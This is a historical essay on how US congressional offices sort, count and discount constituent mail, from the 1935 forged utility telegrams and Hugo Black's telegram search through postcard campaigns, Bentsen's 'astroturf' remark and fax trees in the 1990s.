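# How Legislative Offices Adapted to Mass Mail, from Telegrams and Faxes to AI-Written Messages

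## How a congressional office handles its mail

Mass mail to legislators is correspondence that many people send about one issue at about the same time, usually because a group or company has asked them to as part of an organised campaign. Members of the United States Congress have received it since at least the 1930s, first by telegram and letter, later by postcard, telephone, fax and email. Artificial intelligence now writes some of it. Campaigns often rely on form messages, which an organiser writes and many people send unchanged. An individualised message contains the sender's own words, reasons or story. Congressional staff have long discounted form messages, giving them less weight than individual letters by leaving them unread, unanswered or uncounted.

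Discounting grew out of an office routine that few letter-writers see. Congress consists of the House of Representatives, whose 435 voting members each represent a district, and the Senate, which has two members for each state. Each member has a separate office and decides how it works. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, divided between Washington and the district. Interns and staff assistants answer the phones and open the mail. A legislative correspondent, usually a junior aide, manages the replies. Legislative assistants each cover several policy areas, a legislative director supervises them, and a chief of staff runs the office.

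### Two studies of the mailroom

Abernathy (2015), in *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, gives the most detailed account of this routine. For this doctoral dissertation in political science, she interviewed staff in 29 House offices in 2012, then surveyed 107 offices in 2013 and 2014, 67 online and 40 in person. The respondent was usually the legislative correspondent. The sample resembles the House in party balance (55% Republican, against 54% for the chamber), but another 192 offices declined because their rules forbid outside surveys, and they may handle mail differently. Abernathy relied on the staff's descriptions of their work and did not observe it herself.

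In the summer of 2017, a team led by Mollie Ruskin interviewed and shadowed congressional staff for the OpenGov Foundation, a nonprofit that builds technology for legislatures, as one team member recounts on a project page for *From Voicemails to Votes*. The work took four months and covered 20 offices, according to Government Technology's *When You Call Your Congressperson Do They Listen*. The foundation published its report in February 2018, and FlowingData's *Where constituent input ends up* (2018) reproduced the report's flowchart of where messages go.

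The two studies leave different impressions of how well offices cope. Seamus Kraft, the foundation's director, said 94% of congressional staff lack the technology to do their jobs. In Abernathy's survey, 78.5% of offices had considered their resources sufficient. The questions differ, and so do the dates, which matters because a surge of calls swamped Congress after the 2016 election. Kraft's foundation was also developing a product to fill the gap. I would not trust either figure as a measure of how well offices listen.

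### From the inbox to a code

A congressional office logs, sorts and answers messages in a database called a correspondence system. Emails go straight into it, while letters take slightly longer. By December 2013, 235 House offices had joined a programme that scans their post off-site and loads the images into the database. When a constituent phones, whoever answers has to type in a summary.

Because typing takes time, offices don't log every message. More than 95% of Abernathy's offices logged letters and emails, but only 79% logged phone calls and 56% logged form faxes. Ten of the 107 offices logged Facebook messages. Several staff members said they recorded a call only if the caller wanted or warranted a response. So whether the office keeps any record of the nurse's opinion depends partly on the channel she picks. In 2017 the OpenGov team found offices relying on voicemail boxes that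 quickly filled up. FedScoop's *This OpenGov Foundation tool aims to make calling Congress great again* describes the foundation's response, a tool called Article One that transcribes voicemails and puts them into the correspondence system. Seven offices tried it.

The next step is the residency check, in which the office confirms, usually from a postal address, that the sender lives in the member's district or state. The nurse probably had to enter her ZIP code before she could write anything in the office's web form. On the phone, staff ask for an address, and some callers object that a member of Congress ought to hear from all Americans. Petitions cause more trouble because lobbyists sometimes hand over stacks of signatures without full addresses, which staff then do not enter at all. One aide told Abernathy that such petitions showed a "total lack of understanding of how offices work".

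Some staff believe ethics rules bar them from corresponding with people outside the district. Abernathy considers this a strict reading, since the House ethics manual discourages casework (help with federal agencies) for outsiders but does not forbid replying to them. A shortage of staff time better explains the practice. About a quarter of the offices she studied do record messages from non-residents. Some want a complete record, and a few did so in 2012 because new district boundaries were about to make people in neighbouring areas their constituents.

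The legislative correspondent, or an intern working for that person, then codes the message. The first code is the issue, which 89% of offices record. It can be as broad as "immigration" or can name a particular proposal. The second is the side the writer takes, which 69 offices always record, eight record for some issues, and 30 never record. About half add a note when a message is unusually good or personal. The full text of the nurse's email stays in the database, where an aide could reread it, but aides don't reread a thousand emails the day before a vote. If the office files hers under "health care" with no side, it can later tell little more from the codes than that people wrote about health care.

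### Batching and the reply

Staff answer most messages by batching, which means grouping those on the same issue and side and sending them all one reply. The software helps by grouping emails that share a large percentage of their text. Some offices also sort by the sender's internet address, because messages from one campaign tend to pass through the organiser's website and so share an address. Both methods identify campaign mail and also separate it from individual messages like the nurse's email. Several aides told Abernathy that they found individualised messages this way, which may be why only half of offices flag quality by hand.

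The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, recommends in its guide *How to Deal with a High Volume of Incoming Communications* that staff find out who organised a campaign so that they can write a reply that addresses the participants' concerns. The group might also forward the member's answer to its whole list, which would reduce the number of people who write in.

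For the reply itself, staff look first in the "letter library", the office's stock of texts that senior aides have already approved. If a suitable text exists, the legislative correspondent attaches it, updating it if the bill has moved. If not, someone has to write one. Abernathy asked who takes part, and 99 offices answered:

| Position | Edits existing replies | Drafts new replies | Edits new replies |
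|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent | 77 offices | 89 | 60 |
| Legislative assistant | 44 | 57 | 49 |
| Legislative director | 44 | 18 | 60 |
| Chief of staff | 26 | 8 | 44 |
| Representative | 18 | 4 | 26 |

Approval is a separate step. The legislative director signs off on replies in 68 of the 99 offices and the chief of staff in 60, so in many offices a letter needs both. In 42, the representative also approves new texts, but no representative sorts or batches the mail. These approvals catch political mistakes and bring in people who understand the policy, but they are slow. *Apps Make Pestering Congress So Easy That Politicians Can’t Keep Up*, a 2017 article by Finley, describes aides passing printed copies around the office for successive approvals. It also cites polling by the firm Zogby in which a third of people who emailed Congress got no response.

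Several of Abernathy's interviewees tried to match the quality of a reply to the quality of the message. An email about one hospital might get a paragraph about that hospital, while someone who clicked "send" on a campaign's website would get a stock letter.

### The tally and the mail report

So far only junior staff have read the nurse's message. Her opinion reaches the people who make decisions mainly through the tally, which is the office's count of messages for and against a measure, and the mail report, which is a summary of incoming messages that staff prepare for the member and senior aides.

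Of the 102 offices that told Abernathy about their mail reports, 67 produced one weekly. A few did so daily, every other week or monthly. Nine wrote one only when something prompted it, such as a big issue or a sudden jump in volume, and eight never wrote one.

The reports contain less information than their schedule suggests. Of the 84 offices that described their reports, 60 included the total number of messages received, 45 the number of replies sent, 24 the number of messages still waiting for a reply, and 19 how long those messages had waited. These figures help a chief of staff judge whether the mail operation is keeping up, but they don't show constituents' opinions. Fourteen offices reported only such figures. Another 41 listed the top issues by volume, most often the top three or five, and 29 listed every issue that had come up.

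Only nine offices mentioned a breakdown of messages for and against. The true number may be higher, because Abernathy asked an open question and some offices include the side in the issue label ("pro-comprehensive immigration reform"). Even so, many of these reports could show a representative that 400 people had written about hospital payments but not which side they took. Twenty-one offices attached the text of selected messages, and the nurse's message would have a fair chance of being included there if an aide found it interesting. In the other offices, it would probably reach no one beyond the legislative correspondent unless someone mentioned it in conversation or passed around a draft reply.

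Who receives the report also varies. Of the 90 offices that answered this question, 70 sent it to the chief of staff, 61 to the legislative director, 45 to the member and 40 to the legislative assistants. The Congressional Management Foundation urges offices to stress in their automatic replies that the member gets a tally or summary of all correspondence. That advice looks optimistic when only about half of these offices send the member the report, although members who don't receive it may still hear the tally from an aide before a vote.

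Later interviews with staff are consistent with this. Route Fifty's *How Congress turns citizens' voices into data points* (2019) quotes an aide who said that constituents want to be heard, but the job is "me entering their info into a database." A survey of staff in 26 offices, summarised in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, found that aides used the database to monitor rough sentiment and generate thank-you letters. They considered most digital mail too late, too poorly informed or too far from the member's current concerns to affect policy, and partly blamed tools that let people send messages with almost no effort.

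### Why offices care about mail at all

Staff pass little of the mail's content upward, yet offices spend many hours on it. The oldest reason is re-election. William Bankhead, Speaker of the House in the late 1930s, advised colleagues that "it's the way you handle your mail that determines your reelection". A prompt answer pleases a voter whatever the member does with the voter's opinion. The database also serves as a mailing list sorted by interest, and about three-quarters of the offices in Abernathy's study used it to send people updates on issues they had written about.

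Mail also gives early warning. Members can guess how their district will react to a famous bill, but not to the hundreds of obscure ones, so a burst of angry letters about an unfamiliar provision is an easy way to learn that a vote could hurt them politically. Legislative assistants need this warning as much as members do, since they recommend positions. A lack of mail is harder to interpret. In written testimony to a House committee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) estimates that only about one adult in seven contacts a member of Congress in a year. In his survey of 1,001 adults, more than 40% of those who had not done so believed that members did not care about their concerns.

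Letters can also give a member local facts to use in a hearing or a negotiation. The nurse knows something about her hospital that no lobbyist in Washington is likely to mention. One aide told Abernathy that she reads letters to learn how interested the writer is in a policy and how it affects that person, and that she can learn neither from a message the writer did not personalise.

Casework differs from mail about legislation because the constituent, such as a veteran whose benefits have stopped or a family waiting for a passport, wants the office to press a federal agency. Staff can often get a result. These requests come in through the same phones and inboxes as opinions about bills, so an office cannot stop opening its mail. Members' spending shows how seriously they take this work. LegBranch's *Legislative staff are spending an increasing amount of time on constituent services* reports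 that the median House office raised its spending on constituent-service staff by 67% between 1994 and 2009, to about $408,000 in 2017 dollars.

### Mail as a costly signal

The hard part of handling opinion mail is judging how much each message reveals about its sender. A member worried about re-election wants to find the people who care enough about an issue for it to affect their vote. The member can't see how much people care, but can see how much effort they put into a message. A message that is informative because it took effort or money to send is called a costly signal. The reasoning holds as long as people who care are much more likely than others to take the trouble, even if some letter-writers don't care deeply.

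An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a personal letter can indicate that its writer cares about a bill. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 constituents, or 1,000 people, care enough about the bill for it to affect their vote. If 5% of them write a letter, and 0.01% of the other 99,000 do, the office receives 50 letters from the first group and about 10 from the second. About 83% of the letters therefore come from people who care.

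Now suppose a campaign posts a form message online that takes one click to send. Of the 1,000 who care, 20% send it, for 200 messages. Of the other 99,000, 2% send it, for 1,980 messages. The office receives 2,180 messages, and the chance that a given sender cares is 200 in 2,180, or about 9%.

Written generally, if a share *c* of constituents care, and a share *p* of them and a share *q* of everyone else send a message, then the chance that a sender cares is

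*cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

With *c* fixed, only the ratio of *p* to *q* matters, and it is 500 to 1 for the letter and 10 to 1 for the click. The letter is valuable almost entirely because *q*, the rate at which people who do not much care write anyway, is so small. If that rate rose from 0.01% to only 0.1%, the office would get about 99 letters from these people instead of 10, and the share of letters from people who do care would fall from 83% to 34%.

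By the same numbers, form messages still have some value. A random constituent has a 1% chance of caring about the issue, while someone who sends a form message has about a 9% chance. The campaign also draws messages from 200 people who care, while the letters come from only 50. But the office cannot tell which 200 of the 2,180 senders care.

Congressional staff seem to give weight to constituents' messages roughly in proportion to the effort they take. Abernathy reproduces a Congressional Management Foundation survey that asked staff how much various contacts would influence an undecided member. For individualised emails, 19% answered "a lot" and 69% "some", compared with 1% and 50% for form emails. In-person visits, which take the most effort, scored highest, with 46% answering "a lot". The survey measured staff opinions about influence, not how members voted.

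A campaign can also be a meaningful signal because organising it takes effort. An aide whom the political scientists Kay Schlozman and John Tierney interviewed for a 1986 book argued that a member has to notice anyone with "enough power to get hundreds of people" to write, since that person might influence those people in other ways. On this view, an office learns much more from a thousand identical postcards about the organiser than about the people who sent them.

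The argument's weak point is its assumption that effort reflects how much people care, because effort also depends on education, spare time and confidence. In Neblo's survey, more than 47% of the people who had not contacted Congress found it too difficult or time-consuming, and college graduates were more likely than others to report contacting it. In the example, *p* therefore differs between groups. It might be 10% among retired lawyers who care about the hospital bill and 1% among night-shift workers who care just as much, and an office that counts only letters would hear from the lawyers at ten times the rate.

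## Telegrams and letters, 1930s to 1960s

The effort of sending a message can show how much the sender cares only if the person named on it sent it. In the summer of 1935, members of Congress received more than a thousand telegrams in the names of people from one Pennsylvania town who had not written or paid for them and apparently knew nothing about them.

The telegrams opposed the Public Utility Holding Company bill. Holding companies owned the shares of many local electricity and gas suppliers. One provision, known as the "death sentence", would have let the Securities and Exchange Commission abolish holding companies that could not prove they belonged to a "geographically or economically integrated system". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the provision, and the companies organised against it. According to Beito's *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (2018), congressional offices had received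 more than 800,000 letters and telegrams condemning the bill by the end of June. The House voted down the death sentence at about the same time.

Roosevelt hoped to revive it. His emissary Thomas Corcoran asked Senator Burton Wheeler, one of the bill's authors, to investigate the opposition campaign. Wheeler feared that he would look like a prosecutor and suggested Hugo Black of Alabama instead. On 11 July the Senate created a five-member committee, chaired by Black, to investigate lobbying over this or any other bill. Although the committee had a political purpose from the beginning, it uncovered real fraud.

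### Names from the city directory

Denis Driscoll, a Democratic representative from Pennsylvania, noticed a suspicious number of telegrams from the small town of Warren, many from senders whose surnames began with B. On 16 July the manager of a telegraph company in Warren testified that the agent of a utility holding company had written the messages himself, according to Northern Advocate's *Utility Companies* (1935), a wire report printed in New Zealand. The agent took names from a city directory, put them on 1,300 telegrams and paid to send them all to Washington. Apparently he asked none of the people whose names he used. The manager added that a subordinate had ordered the original copies burnt at the agent's suggestion, although the telegraph company's rule was to keep them for a year.

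The agent worked for Associated Gas & Electric. TIME reported that he admitted sending hundreds of unauthorised telegrams, and that the committee then summoned telegraph and utility men from York, another Pennsylvania town.

Telegrams suited this kind of fraud because they carried no signature or handwriting. A customer handed in a text at one office, and another office delivered a printed copy with a name at the bottom. The agent needed only a directory and money to send telegrams, whereas forging 1,300 letters would have required 1,300 believable styles of handwriting. Paying for a telegram would normally have been evidence that the sender cared about the issue, but here the company paid, so the expense was evidence only of how much the company cared. This was an early case of astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or fabricated campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Forgers used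 real people's names again when messages moved to the web.

In March 1936 a second kind of forgery came out. TIME's *The Congress* reported that Stephen Severson, vice president of a gas and electricity company in Buffalo, New York, had admitted signing the names of some 30 relatives and friends to telegrams against the bill. They lived in his home town of Stoughton, Wisconsin, and he had sent the telegrams to that district's representative. Severson said he did not know who had since destroyed the company's copies of these and 7,000 other telegrams. Officials of Crew Levick, another subsidiary of the same parent company, testified that their telegrams had also been destroyed.

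Severson's telegrams would have been much harder to spot than the ones from Warren, because there were few of them and the names followed no pattern. A residency check would not have caught his telegrams or those using names from the Warren directory, because the people were real and lived where the telegrams said they did. An office's best chance of catching either man was to write back to the supposed senders and see whether any were surprised.

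### How many telegrams were fake

Accounts of this affair cite several large numbers that count different things. The U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*, a short official history, states that private citizens paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams sent to Capitol Hill. The rest were not necessarily forged, because a company could pay for a telegram that a shareholder had gladly agreed to sign.

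| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Telegrams that Severson signed with the names of relatives and friends |
| 1,300 | Telegrams from Warren with names from the city directory |
| About 15,000 | Telegrams of which private citizens paid for three |
| More than 800,000 | Letters and telegrams against the bill by the end of June 1935 |
| About 5 million | Telegrams on all subjects that investigators later looked through |

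The Warren forgeries come to about 0.16% of the 800,000 messages. Even if all 15,000 had been forged, they would be less than 2%. Wendell Willkie, a utility executive who later ran for president, called the fakes "an infinitesimal percentage" of the protests from utility shareholders. He had every reason to play them down, but the proven cases were a tiny share. Beito writes of "thousands" of fake telegrams from Warren and other places, which is about the most the evidence supports. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked all 800,000 and the companies had destroyed many of their copies.

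However many there were, the fakes hurt the companies badly. Industry witnesses were on the defensive for months, and the bill's supporters had an excuse to ignore the genuine protests, which were far more numerous. Congress passed the bill that August with a softer version of the death sentence. HistoryNet credits the hearings with saving the act, but this is hard to prove because Roosevelt was pressing for it anyway. The Senate's history traces the first congressional system for registering lobbyists to Black's investigation.

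### The search of the telegraph offices

A telegraph company, unlike the recipient, knew who had handed in a message and who had paid for it, and federal rules required it to keep copies. Black therefore asked Western Union, the largest carrier, to let his staff search every telegram that passed through its Washington office between 1 February and 1 September 1935. Western Union refused because it expected customers to see this as an invasion of their privacy. Black turned to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the telegraph companies. The commission ordered them to comply and lent him staff.

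The search ran from early October to 3 January 1936. Investigators had lists of people, including company employees, newspaper publishers, activists and every member of Congress, and looked at everything those people had sent or received. They pulled any telegram "in any way connected with lobbying activities", which in practice covered almost any mention of politics. One investigator put the pace at 35,000 to 50,000 telegrams a day, which over 90 days would total 3.2 to 4.5 million. The usual estimate is five million, which Beito finds entirely plausible. Two more carriers joined the search in December, which may account for the difference. The staff copied about 13,000 telegrams.

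The committee had directed its demands to the carriers, so most senders learned that investigators had read their telegrams only when a senator quoted one at them in a hearing, if at all. Black also obtained access to tax returns, some ten years old. His list included two representatives who had opposed the death sentence. By March 1936 the committee had issued more than a thousand subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, and was looking into groups and newspapers that opposed Roosevelt on matters unrelated to utilities.

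The secrecy ended in February 1936, when Western Union began to tell customers about new subpoenas. On 2 March Silas Strawn, a Chicago lawyer and former president of the American Bar Association, sued to stop the company from handing over his law firm's telegrams. Nine days later Alfred Wheat, chief justice of the trial court in Washington, ruled for him. Wheat held that the demand for all of the firm's telegrams went far beyond a legitimate subpoena. He did not object to subpoenas for particular telegrams or people. He made the order permanent in June.

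The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst sued as well, over a telegram in which he had told an editorial writer to call for a congressman's impeachment. Black gave the telegram to the press and, since he already had a copy, withdrew the subpoena. On 9 November 1936 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Federal Communications Commission had acted "without authority of law", and that a telegram does not become public property when its sender hands it to a carrier. The court also ruled that it had no power over the committee, so Black's staff kept the material they had.

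By then the committee had lost most of its support. The liberal columnist Walter Lippmann called it "an engine of tyranny", and the American Civil Liberties Union asked it to return telegrams it had improperly seized. In April the House voted 153 to 137 against paying for the committee's lawyer. The Federal Communications Commission withdrew its help, and the committee never met again with Black as chairman.

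Beito describes Black's search of telegrams as mass surveillance of Roosevelt's opponents. Arthur Schlesinger, whose history of the period is far more sympathetic to Roosevelt, thought Black's questioning often harsh but denied that he dragged in innocent people. That denial is hard to reconcile with a search of several million telegrams. Black's best argument came from the Crew Levick witnesses. The companies had destroyed their own copies, and a sales manager agreed with him that only the telegraph companies could still supply the information.

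That argument justifies going to the carriers, but not reading everything they held. A congressman's suspicion about surnames and one manager's testimony had exposed the Warren fraud three months before the search began. Telegrams to one representative about a single bill would have been enough to expose Severson, and Wheat's ruling left room for a subpoena that narrow. After 1936, committees could therefore still use carriers' records against a particular suspect, but not to audit the mail as a whole. An ordinary member's office could never do such an audit because it has no subpoena power.

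### Comparing the mail with the polls

Genuine letters also misled members, and far more often than forged ones. Until the mid-1930s, offices had little to compare their mail with. Then George Gallup and others began to publish polls based on samples of the whole population, and members could see that their mail did not match public opinion.

TIME's *The Congress* reported that a Gallup poll at the end of May 1940 found the country evenly divided on conscription, and that by August 67% favoured it. The conscription bill had nevertheless stalled under pressure from an odd mixture of opposing minorities. Senator Wheeler led the opposition, and TIME quoted from the admiring telegrams he received. He disputed the poll in a letter that the magazine ran as *Wheeler v. Gallup Poll*. Gallup had asked whether every able-bodied man of 20 should serve for a year, which was not quite what the bill proposed.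 He replied in TIME's *Gallup on Gallup Poll* that a question about the principle of the bill gave virtually the same result. Congress passed the bill that September.

Rowena Wyant and Herta Herzog studied senators' mail about the draft for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. *People Who Write In*, Klempner's 1966 doctoral thesis on opinion letters, describes their interviews. From 30,000 letters to two senators, the researchers selected 800 writers, interviewed 63 of them and reported on the 53 who opposed the draft. Some wrote to achieve something, because they felt a social responsibility, feared being drafted or were pressing a group's demands. Others wrote for the sake of writing, because contact with a senator made them feel powerful or confirmed their standing in the community. The interviewers stopped once they thought that more interviews would turn up no new types, so their results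 describe the range of motives but not how common each one was. The figure of 53 in 63 also doesn't show how the mail as a whole divided.

Herzog also observed that a poor person with little schooling needs a much stronger motive to write than a well-off, educated one. Polls that Klempner collected show that people with more education were more likely to write. Gallup found that 14% of people had at some time written or wired to a member of Congress, including 5% who had done so because someone asked them to. The figure was 35% among people who had finished college and 9% among those who had finished only grade school. Two other polling organisations put the overall share at 14% and 20% and also found that it rose with education.

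A small minority also writes most of the letters. Philip Converse and colleagues interviewed 1,400 people during the 1964 presidential election. About 15% had written to a public official, but 3% accounted for two-thirds of the letters. Klempner estimated from the study's graphs that 70% of letter-writers supported Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican. Among those who did not write, 60% supported Lyndon Johnson, who won with about 61% of the vote. A candidate who judged by the mail would have expected Goldwater to win, and Converse's team thought his campaign had been aimed at people like these letter-writers.

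Roosevelt had made a similar mistake in 1937. When Gallup found most Americans against his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, he didn't believe it and asked his supporters to write. They did, and the letters seem to have made him more confident than public opinion justified. The letters were sincere, but people who disagreed had no reason to answer his request. He pressed on and suffered his first major defeat in Congress. Until then he had been good at using his mail to appeal to voters over the heads of Congress, and he received far more of it than earlier presidents. Abraham Lincoln received a little over 200 letters a day and later presidents 400 to 600, but Roosevelt received 450,000 in his first week and about 8,000 a day after that. The sociologist Leila Sussmann described this growth in "Mass Political Letter-Writing in America" (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 1959) and in her book *Dear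 FDR* (1963).

Polls became respectable evidence in Washington over the following decade. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers, listed conscription among the policies the public had favoured before Congress acted. It also quoted technical advisers to a House committee, who found defects in the pollsters' methods but concluded that scientific sampling could predict the result of a full canvass with "striking accuracy". Members were slower to change. When the political scientist Lewis Dexter asked congressmen in the mid-1950s how they knew what people thought about foreign trade, they almost always talked about their mail.

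### Recognising organised mail

Dexter interviewed members of Congress, mainly from the East and South, and their staff about the 1953 to 1955 fight over the Reciprocal Trade Act, which let the president negotiate lower tariffs. He disguised their districts and described the interviews in a 1955 report, then in articles, including one on congressional mail in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1956, and in *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), a book with Raymond Bauer and Ithiel de Sola Pool. Dexter and White's *People, Society, and Mass Communications* (1964) contains a version of the chapter on what reached congressmen.

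The mail on trade ran about ten to one in favour of protecting American industry. Dexter guessed that four companies (Westinghouse, Dow, Monsanto and Pittsburgh Plate Glass) had prompted 40% or more of it in 1954. He thought the League of Women Voters had directly or indirectly prompted three-quarters of the letters on the other side. These are estimates from interviews, not counts. If they are roughly right, the ratio reflected little more than how hard each side had organised.

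Dexter's interviewees called such mail "stimulated", though a decade earlier the usual term had been "inspired". The Pittsburgh Press' *Voters' letters tell Congress to stop strikes* (1941) reported that members said the letters they received about strikes in defence plants were not inspired. Staff recognised it by the wording, as when every letter made the same argument in similar phrases, and by the stationery, which the organiser had sometimes handed out. One interviewee said you could also tell the hour or minute "someone pushed the button", which was easy to check from the postmark. Some campaigns told people to write in their own words on their own paper, but congressional assistants said that perhaps one writer in fifty enclosed the printed instructions with the letter.

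Copied mistakes also revealed that letters came from a campaign. In 1957 a printer in Seattle sent conservative groups tracts urging them to protest against UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. UNICEF received several hundred letters within a year, more than in the previous ten years combined, and 98% of them repeated the tracts' factual errors and misspellings, according to Klempner.

The best campaigns avoided most of these clues. Pittsburgh Plate Glass persuaded doctors, lawyers, garage mechanics and schoolteachers in its community to write about what foreign competition would do to the town. Dexter and White treat these letters as literally stimulated but without the usual effect, because the writers seemed truly worried. The congressman who showed Dexter the letters knew about the campaign behind them, and Dexter doubted that much organised mail went undetected. His evidence can't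 support that judgement, because he could learn only about campaigns that somebody had noticed.

### What offices did with it

Many offices left organised mail out of the count. One congressman asked his secretary to confirm that no more than five people had written to him about the tariff. She agreed, "except of course, for the pressure groups." Dexter explained this attitude partly by noting that 300 similar letters taught a member little more than one good one. Another member said that if voters had wanted him to weigh the mail, they should have elected a butcher. Klempner reports that Senator Estes Kefauver thought a pencilled page from a respected farmer or businessman would outweigh a hundred form letters.

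Legislators never completely dismissed letters prompted by organized campaigns. Speaker William Bankhead once told a lobbyist that he had received 400 letters on a bill. When the lobbyist pointed out that they were stimulated, Bankhead replied, "Of course they're stimulated, but they're there." Someone who could get 400 people to write might also get them to vote.

Members also used organised mail when it suited them. During the Depression, Congress considered a limit on spending for white-collar relief workers, and one group of workers started a postcard campaign aimed at selected congressmen. The organisers later went to Washington and found the cards stacked in members' offices as visible justification for voting against the limit. All of those members voted against it, and it failed narrowly. Kefauver's rule would have given the postcards almost no weight, but they helped nervous members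 justify their votes. In *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, Yellin argues that massive letter-writing campaigns by ordinary Americans played an important part in Congress's expansion of Social Security, the federal pension system, in the 1950s, and that scholars have overlooked them.

A tally of letters could mislead even when nobody had organised them, because members influenced who wrote. One congressman in Dexter's study, who had campaigned against low tariffs all over his district, reported 2,000 letters supporting his position within three months and none against. People who disagreed presumably saw no point in writing. Many who did write did not know their representative's position. In 1953, for example, Congressman Richard Simpson received letters urging him to vote against his own bill, the Simpson bill.

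Counting letters could also exaggerate the number of people behind them. When the copier company Xerox announced in 1964 that it would sponsor television programmes about the United Nations, it received about 60,000 letters of protest, most of them the work of the John Birch Society, a far-right group. About 15,000 people wrote these letters, an average of four each. Roughly the same number of people wrote in support, but only once each, so the letters ran about four to one against the programmes even though the writers were roughly evenly split.

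One pro-labour senator, already known for championing a higher minimum wage, received letters asking him to support one, and his staff checked the writers of 100 of them. Seventy-five were eligible to register to vote, but only 33 had done so. Dexter and White conclude that he could hardly regard these people as much of an electoral threat or base. He could still introduce himself to a few of them and tell the labour unions where to run their next registration drive.

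## Postcards, phone banks and fax trees, 1970s to 1990s

When only a few hundred letters arrived on a bill, an office could check the writers of 100 of them. By the 1970s there was too much mail for that. Mail to Congress rose from 14.6 million letters in 1970 to 53 million in 1976, according to *Processing Alternatives To Improve Cost Effectiveness And Productivity* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). The 1976 total was nearly 100,000 letters for each member.

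Organisers added to the volume of mail by doing most of the sender's work. With a preprinted, postage-paid card, the organiser followed the bill, found the address, chose the words and paid the postage, and the sender only had to sign. Computerised mailing lists also made it cheaper to find signers, because a computer could pick out the customers or members in a particular district and print an address, or a whole letter, for each one.

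### The banks and the withholding tax, 1983

In 1982 Congress passed a $98 billion revenue bill steered through by Robert Dole of Kansas, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. One provision required banks to withhold 10% of interest and dividends for income tax from 1 July 1983, much as employers already withheld tax from wages. This made it harder to evade tax already owed on interest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Storm over withholding still rumbling* reported that the Treasury expected the change to raise $22.7 billion over five years. Someone with $1,000 in the bank at 9% would lose about 50 cents a year in compound interest. Banks would have to pay for the computer work, which the Treasury estimated at $600 million to $700 million and the bankers at $3 billion.

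The American Bankers Association had 14,000 member banks with 80 million depositors, according to Time's *Tough talk on withholding*. Banks already sent these people monthly statements, so adding a slip that asked them to protest cost little more than the paper. Savings institutions also bought newspaper advertisements with a coupon to clip and mail, and members of Congress received the coupons by the boxload. Time put the total at 22 million pieces of mail, or about 41,000 per member. If every participant wrote to both senators and a representative, the mail came from about 7 million people, roughly one depositor in eleven.

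Dole answered with a mass mailing of his own, *The Truth About Withholding* (1983), which told constituents that many of them "have been seriously misinformed on this subject". President Ronald Reagan threatened a veto in his radio address of 16 April, saying he carried his veto pen "right behind my ear" (Reagan Library transcript). He also spoke of older people who had written to him "very frightened" (American Presidency Project).

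By late March, however, more than half of each chamber was sponsoring bills to cancel the plan. On 21 March the Senate refused, 58 to 37, to kill an amendment delaying it, according to the roll-call database Voteview, but the amendment later fell on a procedural vote. In May a majority of the House forced Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of its tax committee, to bring repeal to the floor, where it passed 382 to 41. The House approved the final version 392 to 18 in July, and Reagan signed it in August.

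### Bentsen and "astroturf"

Insurance companies were already copying the banks. In June 1983, their Committee for Fair Insurance Rates was fighting a bill that would stop insurers from charging men and women different rates. It sent people in key districts a letter to Congress that had their letterhead printed at the top and needed only a signature. Senator Russell Long's office in Louisiana received 2,200 letters, cards and telegrams on the bill. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Mass mailings*, an aide said that the letters did not look like a mass mailing at first glance, but that staff could recognize them because they were "very neatly typed, articulate, and to the point". This test would also have flagged letters from any constituent who typed well and wrote clearly.

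In 1985 insurers campaigned against a Treasury plan to end tax breaks on their products and on employee benefits. Time's *Peddling Influence* reported that they ran television advertisements and sent Congress 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards. By their own estimate, they had saved about $80 billion of the $100 billion in targeted tax breaks by December.

Senator Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, was one of the recipients. He called the pile of cards and letters in his office "generated mail", and the Washington Post of 7 August 1985 quoted him as saying: "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf." AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass used in the Astrodome, a stadium in Houston, and "grass roots" meant political support from ordinary people. The researcher Barry Popik traces the word's history in *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* and thinks Bentsen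 may have coined the political sense. The 1985 remark is the earliest example he gives.

Bentsen used "astroturf" more broadly than people do now. Most of the people who signed the insurers' cards were real, and many presumably agreed with the text, but he complained that the companies had prompted them. As late as 1993 a Canadian newspaper defined astroturfing as campaigning with form letters and preprinted cards. By that definition the banks had astroturfed on a huge scale, but so had unions, environmental groups and anyone else who handed out postcards.

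### How a fax tree spreads an alert

A postal campaign took weeks to organise, while a telephone or fax campaign could take days. In a fax tree, an organisation sends a one-page alert to several people, each of whom forwards it to several others, who do the same. The page usually gives the bill number, the date of the vote and what to ask for. A phone tree works the same way with calls, but a message passed through six conversations can lose details that a faxed page keeps.

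Alerts spread quickly because each recipient passed them on to several others. If 150 groups receive an alert and everyone who gets it passes it to five people who have not seen it, it reaches 750 more people in the first round of forwarding and another 3,750 in the second.

| Round | People newly reached | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 750 | 900 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 4,650 |
| 3 | 18,750 | 23,400 |
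| 4 | 93,750 | 117,150 |
| 5 | 468,750 | 585,900 |
| 6 | 2,343,750 | 2,929,650 |

If forwarding takes half a day, the alert reaches more than 900,000 people within three days, and nobody makes more than five calls. In general, *N* starting points and *k* forwards per person reach *N*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ) people after *n* rounds. Real trees lose people at every step, but this slows them less than one might expect. If only half of the recipients forward the alert, the average falls to two and a half forwards per person, and the tree needs nine rounds instead of six to pass 900,000. Overlap is a bigger obstacle, because in a close community many of the later calls go to people who have already heard.

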